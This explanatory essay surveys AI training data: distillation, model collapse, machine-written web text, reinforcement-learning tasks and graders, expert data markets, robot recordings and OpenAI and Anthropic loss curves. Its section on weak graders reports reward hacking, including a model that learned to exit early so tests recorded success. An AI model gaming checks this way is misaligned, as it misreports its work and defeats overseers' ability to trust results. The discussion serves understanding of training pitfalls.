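Distillation is now routine in mid-training and post-training. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, JD.com had DeepSeek V3.2 write full solutions to real science and mathematics problems, and kept only solutions that matched a known answer or the majority of attempts. *K2-Horizon* used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write both tasks and worked examples. Many of its pipelines do not check the final answer, relying instead on variety and real source files, including 1.3 million office documents and PDFs from code repositories. *A.X K2 Technical Report* also mentions using stronger open models to write pretraining text.

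The strongest closed models are harder to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, and they usually show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (a figure assumed for illustration), that would be about 32 billion tokens, which is a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus but nearly as much as all the post-training data for Olmo 3 7B. Restrictions on distillation therefore matter much more for post-training than for pretraining.

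Other developers can instead legally train on the output of open models whose licences allow it, though these models are usually weaker. The leading developer has no stronger model to copy, but it can have its own model attempt a problem many times and train on the best solutions, which may be much better than the model's usual answer. The K2-Horizon team points out that a teacher model's limits need not apply to the data made with it.

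### Model collapse

If each new model trains on the output of the last, rare facts and unusual phrasing may gradually disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. It can be illustrated by drawing 100 samples from a bell curve with a variance of 1, fitting a new curve to them, drawing 100 samples from the new curve, and repeating the process.

Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the variance of 100 samples is on average 99% of the original curve's. If each round fits a new bell curve to 100 samples from the last one and discards the old samples, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes this average shrinkage, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36%. Rare values become much rarer. Ignoring any drift in the mean, a value that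 was three standard deviations away is now about five away, and the chance of drawing one at least that extreme has fallen from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

Now suppose that all the samples are kept. The second curve is fitted to 200 samples, the third to 300, and so on. Each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total, and the expected variance is

(1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × …

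which settles at about 98%.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text from the one before. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected the same year that real text remains available when models produce more. When they trained small models on children's stories, loss rose from round to round if newly generated text replaced the existing data, but not if it was added to them. They also proved that, for a simple regression model, the error stays below a fixed limit when the data accumulate.

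Both results are convincing under their own assumptions. The web is closer to the second case, since old pages remain in archives. But a developer with limited compute cannot train on everything, and if it samples from a growing pool, the share of real text in its sample falls each year. Kazdan and colleagues later tested this case in *Collapse or Thrive?* and found a gradual decline instead of a runaway one.

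Kang and colleagues describe their evidence as mixed. Training on rewritten pages caused no visible degradation, but training on textbooks written from keywords caused some of the harm that theories of model collapse predict. Their models trained on synthetic text for only one generation, as did those of Niklaus and colleagues. The results therefore support mixing rewrites with real pages, but provide little evidence about what happens after ten generations at the scale of a leading model.

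### Machine-written text on the web

Developers also collect synthetic text without meaning to. Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, found some AI-generated material on 74.2% of new pages, but only 2.5% of the pages appeared to be entirely machine-written. Graphite, another search-marketing company, ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and estimated that about half of those published since late 2024 were written mostly by AI. The two companies looked at different kinds of pages and used different detectors and thresholds, which probably explains most of the gap. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

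Machine-written text in web crawls has shown little sign of harming models so far. FineWeb's builders tracked phrases typical of chatbots, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", and found that they became much more common in crawls from 2023 onwards. Models trained on those crawls did no worse than models trained on earlier ones. People also choose which machine-written text to publish, which may keep some of the worst of it off the web.

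Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023 to keep most machine-written text out of their experiments. A commercial developer can't do this if its model has to cover recent events. For such a developer, the larger problem may be that ten machine-written versions of one news report look like ten new documents but contain only one reporter's observations.

### What generated text can add

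Processing data cannot add information about where the data came from, a classical result in information theory known as the data-processing inequality. A model that has never seen the result of an experiment cannot supply it by rewriting other papers. But the inequality does not account for the computation needed to extract information from data. The product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, yet no ordinary computer could find them in a reasonable time. Writing the primes down adds no information in the classical sense, but it gives the reader numbers they could not feasibly have computed.

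Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account in their 2026 paper *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random to it. By this measure, computation can create useful information, and the order of the data matters. The idea fits the results on rewriting well, but does not by itself predict how much a given set of rewrites will help.

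Research papers often skip the steps between a formula and its result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes turning such derivations into self-contained problems that leave out the answer. Models then work through the missing steps, and the pipeline checks their work against the published result, by calculation or by running code. It repairs or regenerates examples that fail. Reflection used several open models for these jobs so that one model's tendencies would not dominate the text. The finished examples contain no new measurements, but they spell out reasoning that the next model would otherwise have had to reconstruct.

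Checking model-written text can add information that the model did not supply. For example, a model may write two plausible programs when only one works, and running them shows which one. Code and mathematics suit synthetic data partly because such checks are easy to run. A program needs records from a local court to check a model's account of how that court works.

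## Data that must be made: practice tasks, expert work and robot recordings

Reinforcement learning depends on checks, such as running a program to see whether it works. Hall distinguishes pretraining, which uses documents, from post-training, which uses tasks. People had put trillions of tokens of documents online before anyone thought of training on them, but they left very few ready-made tasks, so developers have to make the tasks or pay someone else to.

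### One coding task, step by step

Hall lists four parts of a task: a world to act in, an intent, tools, and a grader that judges how well the result satisfies the intent. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of programming tasks made from public code that illustrate these parts. In one task, a user of the algebra program SymPy has reported that a function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The world is SymPy's code as it stood just before its developers fixed the bug, installed with the other software it needs. The intent is the user's report, and the tools are those a programmer uses, such as a command line and an editor. The grader runs a hidden test of whether the function now handles the expression, and reruns older tests to check whether the change broke anything else.

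During training, the model attempts a task like this many times from the same starting point. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each attempt's score with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Training makes every token in the passing attempts more probable and every token in the failing ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. This method is crude because a useless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the line that fixed the bug.

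If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful only while the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and a model that always passes needs harder tasks. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but a model that succeeds once in 10,000 has only a 0.6% chance. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives this as the reason laboratories still need so many demonstrations by human experts. Training a model to imitate them makes it succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

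A model's attempts at a practice task take a lot of compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize argues that spending this much compute on a badly made task makes little sense. The company sells tasks, and $15 per million tokens is probably well above what a laboratory pays to run its own model, but the argument holds at lower prices too.

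### How few code changes become good tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then installed each old version of the program, ran the tests before and after the change, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass.

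| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 |
| Accepted, tied to an issue and with changed tests | 11,407 |
| Installed and ran, with a test that the change fixed | 2,294 |

Many of the 2,294 tasks were still unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of them and rejected 68.3%. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might fail a correct solution and 38.3% for vague descriptions. One hidden test required a warning whose exact wording the project's developers had settled in a discussion that is not given to the model. OpenAI dropped a task if any one of three reviewers found a serious fault, so it probably lost some good ones. It published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

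Even these tasks had errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about a sixth of the whole set. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description. If the tasks that OpenAI never reviewed are of similar quality, the original 93,139 pull requests contain roughly 600 sound tasks, or one in 150.

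SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, has the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. All three sets are for testing models, and a training set can tolerate more errors. But training on an unfair test wastes compute and makes the model less likely to write correct solutions.

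Examples are much easier to find when they don't have to include tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 issues with their solutions from 37 other projects this way. A model can learn to imitate these solutions, but it cannot practise solving the issues itself without a grader to check its attempts.

### Why software came first

Programmers had been recording their work in a reusable form for decades. Version control keeps every past state of a program, containers preserve the software around it, issue reports describe what someone wanted, and tests check whether the program does it. Hall points out that a computer can also return to exactly the same state after each attempt. A salesperson can't repeat a negotiation 64 times this way, because the customer remembers the earlier meetings.

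Mathematics has some of these advantages, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, observes that reinforcement learning has worked best in fields like these, where the reward is easy to verify.

### Weak graders reward cheating

A grader checks only for a sign of success, and a model may produce that sign without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro thought that 9.4% of its tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. A model trained on such tasks would learn to produce incomplete fixes.

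Outright cheating is a worse problem. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model in training that had learned to exit the program before all the tests had run, so that the grader recorded a success. GRPO rewards this as much as an honest solution. If 4 of 64 attempts fix a bug and 12 exit early, all 16 have the same advantage, and three-quarters of the credit goes to the attempts that cheated. The model then cheats more often in the next round of training.

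For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and the start-ups that supply them. Reward hacking was one of the interviewees' main concerns. Preventing it takes many rounds of letting a model try to exploit the grader and fixing the flaws it finds, which is hard to keep up as a supplier hires more people to write tasks. Good graders are therefore probably scarcer than ideas for tasks.

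### Rebuilding the office

Barber and Denain report that office work, such as updating customer records or filing reports, has become a major area of growth. Agents usually practice these tasks on an imitation of a commercial program or website, where they cannot affect real customers. SemiAnalysis puts the usual price of an imitation website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. A few hundred would cost several million dollars, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Mercor, which recruits experts to train and test models, bought the start-up Deeptune in 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

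A model practising in an imitation program still needs a standard for judging its work. No test can show that a legal memo is sound the way one can show that a software function runs, so an expert writes a marking scheme, or rubric. For a memo on a company takeover, the rubric might give three points for noticing that a contract ends if the company changes owners, two for explaining the consequences, and none if the memo invents a case. A model or another expert then applies the rubric to each attempt. The experts also write the tasks and example solutions, and explain their reasoning.

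A rubric can be as easy to game as a test that checks too little. A model may learn to mention every clause the rubric could reward, which raises its score but makes the memo worse. A rubric also reflects one expert's view of the job, while Foody argues that agents need to know how a particular company does it too, including its systems and standards.

### What expert data costs

Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, six hours spent on one task, its solution and its rubric would cost $2,400, which is also Mechanize's estimate of the cost of the compute a task will use over its lifetime.

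The best recent figures on spending come from Mercor. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a financial document reported by The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). About 91% came from companies that build foundation models. Roughly two-thirds, or about $410 million, went to contractors, enough to pay for a million hours of work even at the lawyers' rate.

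| Company | Revenue | Latest reported valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, first half of 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | About $1.2 billion, 2024 | |
| Scale AI | | More than $29 billion, 2025 |
| Snorkel AI | | More than $3.5 billion, October 2026 |
| AfterQuery | | $3.2 billion, September 2026 |

*大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, gives the figures for Scale and for Surge, the latter from *Forbes*. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) gives Snorkel's valuation, and 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* gives AfterQuery's, up from $300 million in April. Valuations reflect investors' hopes, so revenue is a better guide to how much data the laboratories are buying, although it also includes sales of tests and other services.

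Spending on practice environments alone is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, but no later source seems to give the amount it spent. *Forbes* has reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that that sum covers much more than reinforcement learning.

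In China, a record of the steps a user takes in a task sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440, according to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A complete record of complicated office work can sell for about 10,000 yuan, or $1,500. Licences for books and web text cost far less per token, but a document does not usually show the steps someone took to write it.

High prices have attracted bad suppliers. 虎嗅 describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. Some suppliers do the first 5% of an order carefully and pad out the rest. In response, Chinese laboratories train models with and without each supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data do not help. Buyers also need to trust a supplier's security. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer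 after a data breach.

### Tasks written by models

If models could write good tasks and graders, laboratories would need far fewer experts. This is again easiest in software. In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang and colleagues installed 128 working Python projects, then used programs and models to introduce bugs into them. They kept only bugs that made an existing test fail, so every task had a working grader. This produced 50,000 tasks, more than twenty times as many as SWE-bench, and required only one installation per project instead of one for each old version. However, artificial bugs may differ from the ones people make, and the tasks don't come from users' requests.

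DeepSeek applied a similar idea to planning and office-style tasks for its V3.2 model in 2025. A model filled a small database, wrote tools for searching it, and proposed a task along with a solution and a program to check the answer. It then made the task harder in stages. For example, planning a trip with many conditions on price and timing takes a long search, but checking the plan is easy. DeepSeek discarded every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts, because the task might be impossible and the model would learn nothing from it. It kept 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

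Having models write tasks works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It helps less with tasks such as legal memos, because a model that cannot judge a memo probably cannot write a reliable rubric for one either.

Models can also help people find faulty tasks. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's agents ran the tests, read the code and studied failed attempts, with a researcher making the final decision. They marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. The largest disagreement was over tests that checked too little, which the agents flagged in 4.1% of the tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Such tests reward cheating, so developers should be cautious about relying on models to find them.

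### How far practice carries over

The value of these tasks depends on transfer, meaning how much practice at one kind of task improves a model at others. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. Suppose, using hypothetical figures for the rest, that each of 800 occupations has 20 separate skills, each skill needs 1,000 tasks, and each task costs $2,400 to write. Without any transfer, writing the tasks would cost about $38 billion. If transfer removed the need for nine-tenths of them, the cost would fall to less than $4 billion.

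Patel thinks that learning one skill helps a model little with others. He points to advertisements from Mercor and Surge for narrow specialists, such as people who can turn old documents into polished Word files. In his view, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to teach, and a model becomes a patchwork of skills taught one by one. The advertisements are good evidence that laboratories find specialised data worth buying, but weaker evidence that models would be incompetent without it, since a company will also pay to raise a success rate from 80% to 95%.

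The opposing view is that varied practice teaches general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and trying another approach. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in 2025 that models develop strategies resembling reasoning when they train on many kinds of checkable tasks. People don't have to write out these strategies for the models to copy.

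Direct experiments support a position between the two. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) trained one model on mathematics in two ways. The model also improved in other subjects when trained with reinforcement learning, but often got worse in those subjects when trained to imitate worked solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues' narrow gains from training on worked solutions fit this pattern.

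DeepSeek's experiment is closer to what laboratories do now. Reinforcement learning on its artificial tasks improved the model on separate, more realistic tests of using unfamiliar tools, so this kind of practice can transfer. But a version trained only on coding and web search did not improve on those tests, which included booking flights and changing customer records, even though all of these tasks involve giving commands to a computer and reading its replies.

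Researchers also disagree about whether practice adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt, but the original models solved as many problems or more when allowed hundreds. This suggests that training mostly taught the models to choose approaches they could already find. The experiments used models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so the same limit may not apply to longer training on harder tasks.

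Together, the results suggest that a developer needs tasks from each broad kind of work but not from every job. It is still unclear how broad each kind can be. A convincing test would leave an entire occupation out of the training tasks, including its software and rubrics, and then compare the model with one trained on that occupation's tasks. Laboratories may have run such tests, but they have little reason to publish them.

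### Recording robots and people

The web has little of the data needed to train robots. A video of someone folding a shirt shows the movements, but not the commands that would make a robot's motors reproduce them. Most general robot systems now use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the next movements. The model learns from recordings that pair images with movements.

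The most direct way to get such recordings is for a person to control the robot remotely. *EgoWAM* (2026) describes a set-up in which an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls two robot arms, each with a simple gripper and a wrist camera. A third camera records the scene from roughly where a person's head would be. The recordings match the robot exactly, but each hour of recording takes an hour of a person's time and occupies a robot.

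Filming people is much faster than recording robots. People can wear a camera or headset while they cook, clean or work, without a robot. According to 姚, Mecka AI, which raised $60 million at a valuation of $500 million, recruits people to wear motion sensors and film everyday activities with their phones. The largest collections of human video are now far larger than the usual collections of robot recordings, based on figures from *Ego Guidance* (2026), *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) and Lorica.

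| Collection | What it records | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| DROID, after filtering | Remote-controlled robot arms | 230 |
| Several robot datasets combined | Mostly remote-controlled robots | About 8,000 |
| Ego4D | People, without hand movements marked | 3,976 |
| EgoScale | People, with estimated hand movements | 20,854 |
| UniHand-2.0 | People and 30 kinds of robot | More than 35,000 |
| DreamDojo | People | About 44,000 |
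| Dyna | People | More than 1 million |

The robot datasets are so small partly because it is hard to put robots into thousands of different kitchens and workshops, and a hundred thousand hours at the same table would add little variety. Paying for the hours is easier. If an operator and a robot cost $50 an hour (an assumed figure), a million hours would cost $50 million, less than many robotics companies have raised.

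Simulation avoids this problem because a program generates the rooms, objects and robots. The program can restart after every attempt and has the exact position of every object, so it can also grade the attempts. In 2025, Tian and colleagues trained a robot model entirely on simulated recordings, a collection called InternData-A1, and found that it matched a leading model of the same design trained on real recordings. They tested on both physical and simulated robots. Simulators still represent cloth, liquids and friction poorly, and someone has to design the objects and tasks.

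### Scaling laws for movement

The robotics company Generalist reported in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data, and that its collection was growing by 10,000 hours a week. As training data increased, the model's error in predicting movements on new tasks fell along a power law, as it does for language models. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion kept improving. A robotics developer using a small model could therefore conclude too early that more recordings won't help.

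EgoScale, from February 2026, found a similar pattern with human video. Loss fell by a roughly constant amount each time the hours of video doubled, up to 20,854 hours. Models with lower loss also succeeded more often on a real robot hand. This matters because a model can predict movements well on average and still fail a task, for example by knocking over a cup through a small error at the moment of contact.

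Each of these laws describes one company's data or one set of tasks. They make it likely that more recordings will help, but they cannot show how many hours of recordings a robot would need before it could work unsupervised in an unfamiliar house.

### Turning human video into robot data

*Ego2Robot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how to convert first-person video into recordings that look as though a robot had made them. A program tracks 21 points on each hand. The distance between the thumb and a weighted average of the index and middle fingertips sets how wide the robot's gripper opens, and the midpoint between them sets the gripper's position. The team then slows the movements by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people move much faster than remote-controlled robots.

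The next step is to replace the person in the video with a robot. One program finds the human arms and another fills in the background behind them. The team then tries many positions for the robot and keeps the one from which its arm can reach most of the hand's path. A simulator draws the arm there, hidden behind any object nearer to the camera. Finally, automatic checks remove impossible movements, sudden jumps and clips in which the robot's actions no longer match the person's.

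The team began with about 1,940 hours of video and produced 18,561 hours of robot data, mostly by drawing 15 different robots into the same scenes. Fifteen copies of the video would total about 29,100 hours even without the slowing, so the checks must have removed more than a third of the material. The robot data contains no more variety of human activity than the original video.

Wang and colleagues tested the data by pretraining robot models on different mixtures for the same number of steps, then fine-tuning each model on 50 simulated tasks.

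| Success in simulation | Robot data only | Half robot data, half converted video |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 62.2% | 68.1% |
| Randomised scenes | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Objects not seen in that task's training | 29.3% | 39.6% |
| A different arm, the Franka Panda | 7.0% | 5.3% |

Converted video helped most with unfamiliar objects, which makes sense because people handle many different things. But it did not replace robot data. Without robot recordings in pretraining, the best combination of converted and raw video reached only 37.3% in randomised scenes. On a real robot trained with 20 remote-controlled demonstrations, adding the mixed pretraining and about seven minutes of converted video per scene raised success by 14 percentage points at putting blocks in a drawer and 13 at inserting a screw.

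Converting human video into robot training data can greatly improve a robot's success rate. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* cites an experiment called EgoEngine in which a robot trained directly on human video succeeded 3% of the time. Adding a part of the model that predicts actions raised this to 43%, and the full conversion, including corrections in a physics simulator, raised it to 51%. A hand path can look right but be impossible for a robot to carry out given the weight and friction of a real object.

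Later systems generate more of the views a robot's cameras would capture. *EgoMirror* (2026) generates views from the robot's wrists as well as its head, and reports that training on them worked about as well as training on real demonstrations on five tasks. But *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) warns that filling in the background can alter the object in the hand or the place where the fingers touch it, which are the most important parts of the image for a robot.

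Processing recordings can take as much work as filming them. Lorica reports that Dyna had to raise its processing capacity from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week. He concludes that roboticists have not found a data source equivalent to the web and are instead building systems to turn human experience into usable data.

### What robots still cannot do

Even the better mixture in Wang and colleagues' experiment failed with unfamiliar objects about 60% of the time, and almost always failed on the Franka arm. The method also reduces a hand to two fingertips, so it discards the finger movements people use to turn a key or tie a knot. Ordinary video does not record touch or grip force. Sensor gloves can capture some of this, but the large video collections mostly lack it.

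Patel writes that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. He adds that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. If an operator can tidy a room through a robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's hardware is good enough for the job, and the robot lacks the skill to control it. Some tasks do need better hardware, since many operators would also fail at them with present grippers. For the rest, it remains uncertain whether robots will get the skill from more recordings or from models that learn more from each one.

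## Whether data has slowed progress so far

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that AI had reached "peak data". Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet, so pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He expected near-term progress to come from agents, synthetic data and models that compute for longer before they answer. For the longer term he hoped for a new way of scaling. As a precedent he showed a chart of brain size against body size, on which humans and their extinct relatives follow a steeper line than other mammals.

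In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, later released as GPT-4.5, was a smaller advance than earlier ones, partly because good text was scarce. Sutskever was right that text grows much more slowly than compute, but this doesn't show when the shortage starts to slow progress. Villalobos and colleagues expected a single training run to use the whole stock of text only around 2028. For almost two years, outsiders could not check whether a shortage had already slowed progress, because the leading laboratories rarely published their models' losses.

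### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the first long series of loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It covers the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which they had not trained on. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large corpus, so he treats loss as the key to following progress. He published the figures to support a proposal that laboratories agree on common safety limits based partly on loss.

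overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the model gives each correct token about 16% more probability on geometric average, which makes a 100-token piece of code about 3 million times more probable.

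Two days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, analysed the series of 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and about one at the second. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A wide range is expected because the second line covers less than ten months.

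There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small by OpenAI's own account, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. He also mentions that OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so if each new token holds more code, a better model can end up with the same loss. If the new tokens held 10% more code (an invented figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.90 would equal about 0.82 on GPT-4's scale, a large improvement that the chart would not show. The tokenizer change could therefore make the curve before 2026 look too flat, but it would not explain the fall since then unless the tokenizer changed again.

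A private codebase also has its own coding patterns. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the test code, later OpenAI models might predict it unusually well.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. A data shortage could produce such a plateau, and Sutskever gave his talk in the middle of it. But the later improvement is hard to reconcile with a shortage, since the web did not suddenly grow in February 2026.

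gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime for a few successively larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to improve on it.

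The criticism is a good one because, if research from 2024 and 2025 reached a finished model only in 2026, the first slope is too flat and the second too steep. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76, spread evenly over the four years or so since GPT-3.5, is about 0.06 a year, which is more than twice the slow rate but little more than a third of the fast one. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70, the start of Pachocki's window, in less than five months at the fast rate, but in about a year at the average rate.

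Figures from a second company help to distinguish a general shortage of text from trouble inside OpenAI. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic uses different test data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

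Both companies can draw on much the same public web, so if that data had run short in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic should have stalled as well. Anthropic may have had better books or better synthetic data, but if one company could get around a shortage that way, the shortage was not general.

Anthropic's compute budgets also suggest that it has not come close to the limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A run of that size uses about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 41 trillion if the model is overtrained by a factor of 5, at 100 tokens per parameter. Four passes over 11 trillion distinct tokens would roughly supply the larger amount, and Beam's developers collected more than 11 trillion. Anthropic would have to overtrain its models far more heavily to need anything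 like the 300 trillion tokens of the effective stock.

### What the curve cannot separate

Raschka takes OpenAI's series as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing. That is fair for 2026, though OpenAI's pretraining seems to have barely improved for most of the three years before. The series is much weaker evidence about the cause of the improvement, because a larger model, more tokens, cleaner text, a better mixture and a better training method all lower the same number.

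Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. If a newer model reached a lower loss with the same compute, the gain must have come from better data or better methods. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to train one model with its new recipe on its old corpus and another with its old recipe on its new corpus. The September 2026 experiment that attributed most of the gains since 2019 to better corpora made this comparison, but only with very small models. No laboratory seems to have published such a comparison for its leading models.

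The scaling law from 2022 can't be used to calculate how much extra data or compute it would take to lower the loss on OpenAI's code by 0.15. Its constants are for general text and imply a minimum loss of 1.69, and every loss in OpenAI's series is far below that.

A further difficulty is that OpenAI's test uses code. Raschka gives adjusting the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that may still bring gains. A developer who raised that share would probably lower its model's loss on OpenAI's test even if the model got no better at history or law. Changing the mix can have a large effect on code alone. In the experiment by Roberts and colleagues, mixing in rewritten pages cut the loss on code by more than a third but did not change the loss on ordinary web pages.

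Training data for code is also easier to supply than data for most subjects, because models can write large amounts of code and tests can remove the programs that fail. The same 13 models might show a different curve on clinical notes or Turkish newspapers. Publishing such curves would reveal little more to competitors than OpenAI has already disclosed, and they would be far better evidence on whether data for some subjects is running short.

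### Progress that loss does not measure

Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, and Kaplan objects to it as a yardstick mainly because so much of the recent progress came after that point. He compares OpenAI's losses with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal reports the scores below, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the index.

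| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses within 0.002 of each other, but the score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than any of the three but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss sets a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum.

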